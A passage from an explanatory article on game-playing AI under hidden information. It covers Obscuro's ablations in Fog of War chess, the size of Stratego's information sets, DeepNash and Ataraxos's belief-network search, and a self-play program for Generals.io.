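| Obscuro v version with frozen strategies | 532–96–372 | 58.0% |
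| Obscuro v version where both players explore | 4,535–1,583–3,882 | 53.3% |
| Obscuro v version with equal weights in Resolve | 4,595–1,478–3,927 | 53.3% |
| Obscuro v version with a simple evaluation | 787–63–150 | 81.9% |
| Version without the first four techniques v 2021 program | 711–30–259 | 72.6% |
| Version with a simple evaluation v 2021 program | 5,258–486–4,256 | 55.0% |

Of the four search techniques, limiting the randomness made by far the biggest difference. Mixed strategies may still be important in Fog of War chess, but Obscuro has only a few seconds to compute its strategy, and some of the probabilities in it are temporary fluctuations or mistakes.

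The new program easily beat the 2021 one even without the four techniques. Much of the progress therefore came from replacing linear programming with growing-tree CFR. Some may also have come from a newer version of Stockfish, since the 2021 program used version 13.

Replacing Stockfish with a simple evaluation, which counts only the pieces and how many squares each side can see, weakened Obscuro more than any other change. This version still narrowly beat the 2021 program, which used Stockfish, so good search made up for a crude evaluation in that match.

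More thinking time helped too. In each of these matches, Obscuro played 10,000 games against a copy of itself with half as much time.

| Seconds per move | Score of the slower copy |
|---|---|
| 1/8 v 1/16 | 56.4% |
| 1/4 v 1/8 | 56.5% |
| 1/2 v 1/4 | 56.7% |
| 1 v 1/2 | 54.0% |
| 2 v 1 | 53.7% |
| 4 v 2 | 52.3% |
| 8 v 4 | 52.4% |
| 16 v 8 | 52.3% |

The first three doublings of thinking time each added about 45 rating points, and the last three each added about 16. If the gains can be summed, going from a sixteenth of a second to 16 seconds adds about 240 points, which is roughly the difference in strength that Obscuro's 16–4 win corresponds to.

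These times, like those in all the matches between programs, exclude the time spent updating the list of possible positions. When the list is long, an update could easily take longer than a search of a sixteenth of a second, so the fastest versions may have used far more time than the table shows. The comparisons between versions of Obscuro should still be fair, because updates were untimed for both sides. The games against people used a real chess clock.

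### How far the results go

The games against humans were all blitz. People rarely play slow Fog of War chess, so this was a natural test, but it doesn't show how Obscuro would do against an expert with an hour to think, or how much a perfect opponent could win. The half-pawn gap applies only within the search tree and doesn't account for positions that Obscuro left out or that Stockfish misjudged.

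Another weakness is that Obscuro samples new positions uniformly, so an arrangement that no sensible opponent would choose is as likely to enter the search as one that most opponents would. Zhang and Sandholm suggest using a model of the opponent's behaviour instead. The gain may be large, since a trained network for reconnaissance blind chess ranked the true board first more than half the time.

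Zhang and Sandholm also don't report testing different sample sizes. The 2021 program used at least 200 positions, which they considered a reasonable balance between covering the information set and searching deeply. Obscuro uses 256, and its published results don't show whether 100 or 1,000 would work better.

The approach depends on keeping the full list in memory. For the position with locked pawns, the list would contain about two billion positions and take up about 60 gigabytes at 32 bytes each. A single unseen move could then multiply that number many times. The 2021 program guarded against this with a small penalty for moves likely to leave it with a very large set, although the penalty rarely mattered. In other games, players may have fewer chances to keep their sets small by looking for information.

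In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) train a neural network to generate possible histories, one move at a time, from what a player has observed, so they don't have to list them all. They tested this in Battleship and in Goofspiel, a card game with secret bids. The program used the generated histories to improve its strategy during play. In Battleship, it won more than 80% of games against opponents that didn't improve theirs this way.

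One version searched only from histories in the player's own information set and seemed to do worse with more time, while versions that used the common-knowledge set did better. This suggests that ignoring what the opponent might believe can hurt the search, but the result doesn't directly apply to Obscuro, which keeps the order-2 set and improved with every doubling of its thinking time.

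## Stratego: sampling hidden pieces from a trained network

Obscuro needs a full list of the possible positions, but in Stratego the information set is already too large to list at the first move. Each player arranges 40 pieces on the four rows nearest them on a 10×10 board. The opponent can see where the pieces stand but not what they are. The players take turns moving one piece, usually by one square. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players learn what the two pieces are. The lower-ranked piece normally leaves the board, or both do if their ranks are equal. A player wins by capturing the enemy flag or by leaving the opponent without a legal move.

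The flag and six bombs never move. The other 33 pieces are eight scouts, five miners, four sergeants, four lieutenants, four captains, three majors, two colonels, a general, a marshal and a spy. There are 40! ways to place 40 different pieces on 40 squares, but swapping two scouts changes nothing. Dividing by the number of ways to reorder the pieces of each type gives

40! ÷ (8! × 6! × 5! × 4! × 4! × 4! × 3! × 2!) ≈ 1.4 × 10^33

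Each player in Stratego has about 1.4 × 10^33 possible arrangements. A computer that listed a billion of them per second would need about 4.5 × 10^16 years, roughly three million times the age of the universe. The common-knowledge set contains every combination of the two players' arrangements, or about 2 × 10^66. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) gives 10^66 as the number of arrangements for each player, but that figure is right only for both players together. A public belief state like the ones used in poker would need a probability for every arrangement on each side.

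### A set that shrinks slowly at first

The set never grows, because every move is public and a piece never changes type. How much it shrinks depends on what the player learns. Each row of this table starts from the full set.

| What the player learns | Share of arrangements left | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| A piece has moved one square, so it isn't a bomb or the flag | 33/40 | 1.2 × 10^33 |
| A piece has moved several squares at once, so it is a scout | 8/40 | 2.8 × 10^32 |
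| Ten different pieces have moved | 11% | 1.5 × 10^32 |
| A battle has revealed the marshal | 1/40 | 3.5 × 10^31 |
| All 33 movable pieces have moved | 1 in 18.6 million | 7.6 × 10^25 |

Even the last row leaves far too many arrangements to list. The set becomes small only when most pieces have been captured or revealed. Ten hidden pieces have at most 10! = 3,628,800 arrangements, and five have at most 5! = 120.

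### Possible arrangements and likely ones

Finding an arrangement that fits the record is much easier in Stratego than in Kriegspiel. A program just has to assign the remaining types to the hidden pieces, giving the flag and bombs only to pieces that have not moved. But no sensible player would choose most of the arrangements found this way.

For example, many players surround their flag with bombs, since only miners can remove them. In a random arrangement, bombs fully enclose the flag about 0.2% of the time. The program Ataraxos encloses its flag about two-thirds of the time (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). Against an opponent who did the same, this habit alone would make the effective size of the set more than 30 times smaller. That is nearly as large a reduction as learning where the marshal is, although the habit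 doesn't rule out any arrangement.

Moves also change the belief without changing the count. Suppose a player's general has already shown itself in a battle, and an unidentified enemy piece that has moved before now steps up next to it. Only the marshal outranks the general. If all 33 of the enemy's movable pieces are still hidden, the chance that this one is the marshal was 1/33, or 3%. If the opponent would make this move half the time with the marshal, but only one time in fifty with any other piece as a bluff, the chance is now

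0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 32 × 0.02) = 44%

The information set is the same size as before the move. A Stratego program therefore gains much more from a good estimate of which arrangements are likely than from knowing how many are possible.

### DeepNash: playing without search

DeepMind's program DeepNash avoided the problem by not searching. Perolat and colleagues estimate that Stratego's game tree has 10^535 nodes, 10^175 times as many as Go's, and DeepMind (2022) judged that game-tree search could not scale to it. DeepNash instead used a neural network, trained through self-play, to choose each move directly from what the player had observed, without keeping an explicit belief about the hidden pieces.

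In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on the website Gravon and reached third place in its all-time ranking. Sokota and colleagues point out that most strong players had left Gravon by then, and that the opponents didn't know they were playing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players who played it, including the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer.

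### Three networks

Ataraxos also learned by playing against itself, but it adds a belief and a search. Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, reports that *Nature* published the work on 30 September 2026. The program has three neural networks:

- The setup network arranges the 40 pieces at the start.
- The move network gives a probability for each legal move and predicts who will win.
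- The belief network predicts what the opponent's hidden pieces are.

The first two learned together over 163 million games. When information is hidden, self-play can cycle through the same strategies. In rock paper scissors, a program might learn to play rock, then paper to beat it, then scissors, then rock again. Ataraxos dampens such cycles by limiting how far each update can change the strategy and by penalising strategies that are too far from random play. The penalty and the updates to the move network both shrink during training. When Sokota and colleagues reduced the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit. The program stayed weak when they reduced it too slowly.

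The belief network trained afterwards on games that the finished program played against itself. The correct answer is always available in these games, because the training software has access to both players' pieces. The network's input includes which pieces have moved, which have threatened or retreated from known enemy pieces, and which have passed up a chance to attack. The belief network is nearly four times as large as the move network.

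The belief network produces a full arrangement by predicting the hidden pieces one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account. Suppose three pieces are still hidden: the flag, a bomb and a miner. The network gives a 60% chance that the first is the flag. If it is, the network gives a 90% chance that the second is the bomb, which leaves the miner for the third. This arrangement therefore has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The program can sample it with that probability without calculating the probabilities of the other five arrangements. At the start of the game, sampling one arrangement takes 40 predictions, each with at most 12 possible answers, so the program doesn't have to compare all 10^33 arrangements.

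In reconnaissance blind chess, Bertram and colleagues use a network to weight the boards on an existing list. Ataraxos samples likely arrangements more often than unlikely ones, so it doesn't need a list.

### A search that makes one small update

On each turn, Ataraxos searches as follows:

1. It draws about 1,000 ÷ (number of legal moves) arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces. With 25 legal moves, that makes 40 arrangements.
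2. It tries every legal move on every sampled board and continues each game until the two sides have made 40 moves between them. After the first move, the move network plays both sides.
3. It estimates the value of each final position with the move network, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and averages the results for each legal move.
4. It shifts the move network's probabilities towards the moves with higher averages, and draws its move from the new probabilities.

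The search starts like determinization, with a sampled board on which every piece is known. But in the simulated games, each side chooses its moves using only what it would have observed. The simulated opponent therefore can't see Ataraxos's hidden pieces, and the search avoids strategy fusion.

The new probability of a move is proportional to

(e^q × r^0.002 × p^0.02)^(1/0.022)

where q is the move's average value, p is its probability according to the move network, and r is its probability if the player picked a piece at random and then one of that piece's moves. The formula is a compromise. It raises the expected value of the move but charges a penalty for leaving the move network's strategy, and a smaller one for moving away from random play.

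Suppose three pieces can move, each in only one way, so that r is the same for all three moves.

| Move | Probability before search | Average value | Probability after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.10 | 19% |
| B | 30% | 0.12 | 25% |
| C | 10% | 0.16 | 56% |

Move C's advantage over A is equivalent to winning 3% more games. This makes C the most likely choice, but Ataraxos would still play A or B 44% of the time. Without the penalty for deviating from the move network's strategy, Ataraxos would play C almost every time.

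### Why it can ignore the rest of the common-knowledge set

The move network in Ataraxos already provides a strategy for every arrangement either player might have. The search changes only the current decision and keeps the rest of that strategy fixed. Ataraxos therefore doesn't recompute its play for the other arrangements it might have, whereas poker programs plan for every hand they could hold.

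Keeping the rest of a strategy fixed can be risky. In the earlier game of heads or tails with a secret number from 1 to 100, it made player 1 switch from playing heads slightly too often to never playing heads.

A small step avoids this. If player 1 only lowers the frequency of heads from 52% to 50% after seeing one number, the same calculation will lower it to 50% after every other number, so the whole strategy will be correct. The search in Ataraxos imitates a training update. Training improves the strategy through many small changes at many information sets, none of which solves the common-knowledge set. During play, Ataraxos works out one more such change, but only for the information set it is in. It can take a larger step than in training, because it has used far more computation on this one decision and because the change doesn't affect its play anywhere else.

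Sokota and colleagues tested how much different parts of the search matter. The ratings use the same kind of scale as chess ratings. The searches simulate 1,000 games of 40 moves unless the table gives other numbers.

| Version | Seconds per move | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Move network without search | 0.004 | 2095 |
| 200 simulated games, 10 moves each | 0.26 | 2169 |
| Full search | 1.26 | 2218 |
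| Full search, with hidden pieces sampled as if the opponent had played at random | 1.07 | 2148 |
| Full search without the penalty for leaving the move network's strategy | 1.26 | 1733 |

The full search adds 123 rating points, so the version with search should score about 67% against the version without it. More than half of this gain disappears when the program replaces its trained belief with one that assumes random play. The ratings in those two rows are uncertain by about 40 points each, so the size of the loss is approximate.

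Removing the penalty weakens the program far more, leaving it much weaker than it is without any search. Sokota and colleagues explain that search without the penalty exploits quirks of the move network that other opponents don't share. The small step also limits how much search can achieve, since the search imitates a single update however long it runs. They suggest that ideas from knowledge-limited subgame solving, the method behind Obscuro, could let the program benefit from more time.

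### Beliefs about an opponent who plays differently

The belief network learned from Ataraxos's games against itself, so it predicts what the hidden pieces would be if the opponent played like Ataraxos. A human may arrange and move their pieces differently. For example, if a player never bluffs with weak pieces, a hidden piece they place beside an enemy general would be the marshal more often than the network predicts.

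Sokota and colleagues reply that the search is meant to estimate what a move is worth in self-play, not how well it will do against the actual opponent. A training update needs the self-play value, whoever the opponent is. The belief, the simulated moves and the predicted results all come from the same self-play strategy, so together they estimate that value. In self-play Ataraxos is its own opponent, so the belief network can learn O(h), the opponent's part of the formula for beliefs.

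This reply is sound if the aim is a strategy that is hard to exploit, but Ataraxos can't take advantage of an opponent's habits, however obvious. It may also misjudge situations that rarely arise when it plays itself. To help the belief network handle unfamiliar positions, Sokota and colleagues randomly switched off parts of it during training, a standard way to keep a network from relying too heavily on details of its training data.

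### Results in Stratego

The best evidence that opponents can't easily exploit Ataraxos comes from its match with Niemeijer, who has won more major Stratego titles than anyone else. They played 20 games over three weeks in 2025. Niemeijer was paid $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 per win and $50 per draw. He knew that the program wouldn't adapt to his play, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. AtaraxosAI's archive of the games, *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, reports that Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had worked on DeepNash, considered this a large handicap for the program.

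Ataraxos won 15 games against Niemeijer, drew 4 and lost 1. If the players had been equally strong and the games independent, Ataraxos would have had less than a 0.03% chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games. The games weren't independent, because Niemeijer could learn from one to the next, but that should have helped him. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 world championship. These results show that it is stronger than the best humans, but they don't show how much a perfect opponent could win against it.

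Players who watched the games noticed that Ataraxos's pieces were unusually hard to identify from how they moved. Its setups were also less predictable than humans' setups, and it sometimes bluffed in ways that humans consider too risky. As in Fog of War chess, unpredictability keeps the effective size of the opponent's information set large.

Ataraxos was also far cheaper to train than DeepNash. The figures for DeepNash's training time and cost are based partly on what one of its programmers remembers.

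| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | about 160 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | about 50 billion |
| Training time | 2 to 3 months on 1,024 nodes of Google's AI processors | 1 week on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, then 4 days on 4 |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | less than $8,000 |

Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match between the two programs, but DeepNash's code no longer worked.

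### The same method in other games

Sokota and colleagues built programs of the same design for three other games. One of them, Barrage Stratego, uses only eight pieces per player, so a player faces at most 20,160 possible arrangements at the start. Without search, the move network beat the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world in matches of 50 games each. Its closest match was against the top-ranked player, Niemeijer, whom it beat 26–21 with 3 draws. With search added, it beat him 31–14 with 5 draws, although he had had 50 games to study its setups.

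In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. The five-player version has more than 5 × 10^27 possible deals. The program achieved a perfect score in 27% of five-player games without search and in 58% when all five players searched. The programs set new records for games with two to five players.

In the card game dou dizhu, the program beat PerfectDou, the previous best, by an average of 0.199 points per deal with search and 0.152 without it. Hanabi and dou dizhu aren't one-on-one contests, so the usual equilibrium guarantees for two-player games don't apply, but the results show that the method works well there in practice.

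### Generals.io: a learned memory instead of a search

A program for the online strategy game Generals.io also plays better than the best humans, without searching or sampling hidden positions. In the two-player game, each side starts with one base, called a general, on a map of up to 23×23 squares. Players move armies to claim territory and win by capturing the enemy general. They see only their own squares and the eight around each, but a public scoreboard shows how much land and how many troops each side has.

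The information set can grow very quickly, because each player may move an army every half-second and most of the opponent's moves are out of sight. Players also don't know where the enemy general is, except that it is at least 17 steps from their own.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network through self-play for seven days on four processors. Each turn, the network uses what the player knows to assign a probability to every possible move in a single pass, without looking ahead. This takes about 32 milliseconds on a laptop.

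Simple rules maintain a record of what the program has seen, which forms part of the network's input:

- every square the player has ever seen, and the mountains, castles and generals found there
- the size of the enemy army last seen on each square, and how long ago that was
- changes in the visible armies over the last seven turns
- the opponent's totals of land and troops over the last 512 turns

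The scoreboard history helps the program infer what the map doesn't show. For instance, if the opponent's land total keeps rising, they are expanding out of sight. The program remembers observations but keeps no list of possible positions and no explicit probabilities.

The network seems to have learned something like a belief about where the enemy general is. Straka and colleagues examined its 56 attention heads, the components that control which parts of the input the network draws on, and found one that tends to focus on the general's likely location. Once the two sides had met but before the general was visible, this head focused on the correct 3×3 block of squares on 32% of turns, and on that block or a neighbouring one on 79%, compared with 1.6% and 12% for random guesses. In one game, its focus narrowed to a single area while no enemy appeared, perhaps because an opponent who started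 nearby would already have arrived. Straka and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the network uses the information to choose its moves.

The program played on the public two-player ladder from April to June 2026. It came first in all ten weekly rankings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. Counting some later games, its records against the two highest-rated humans were 189–67 and 32–18. It also won all 13 of its rated games against Human.exe, a hand-written program that explicitly tracks where hidden armies may have gone and works out where the enemy general could be. The half-second turns probably favour a program over people, so the results against humans may partly reflect speed. Human.exe is also a program, so the wins against it are better evidence that a network can handle hidden information well without an explicit belief.
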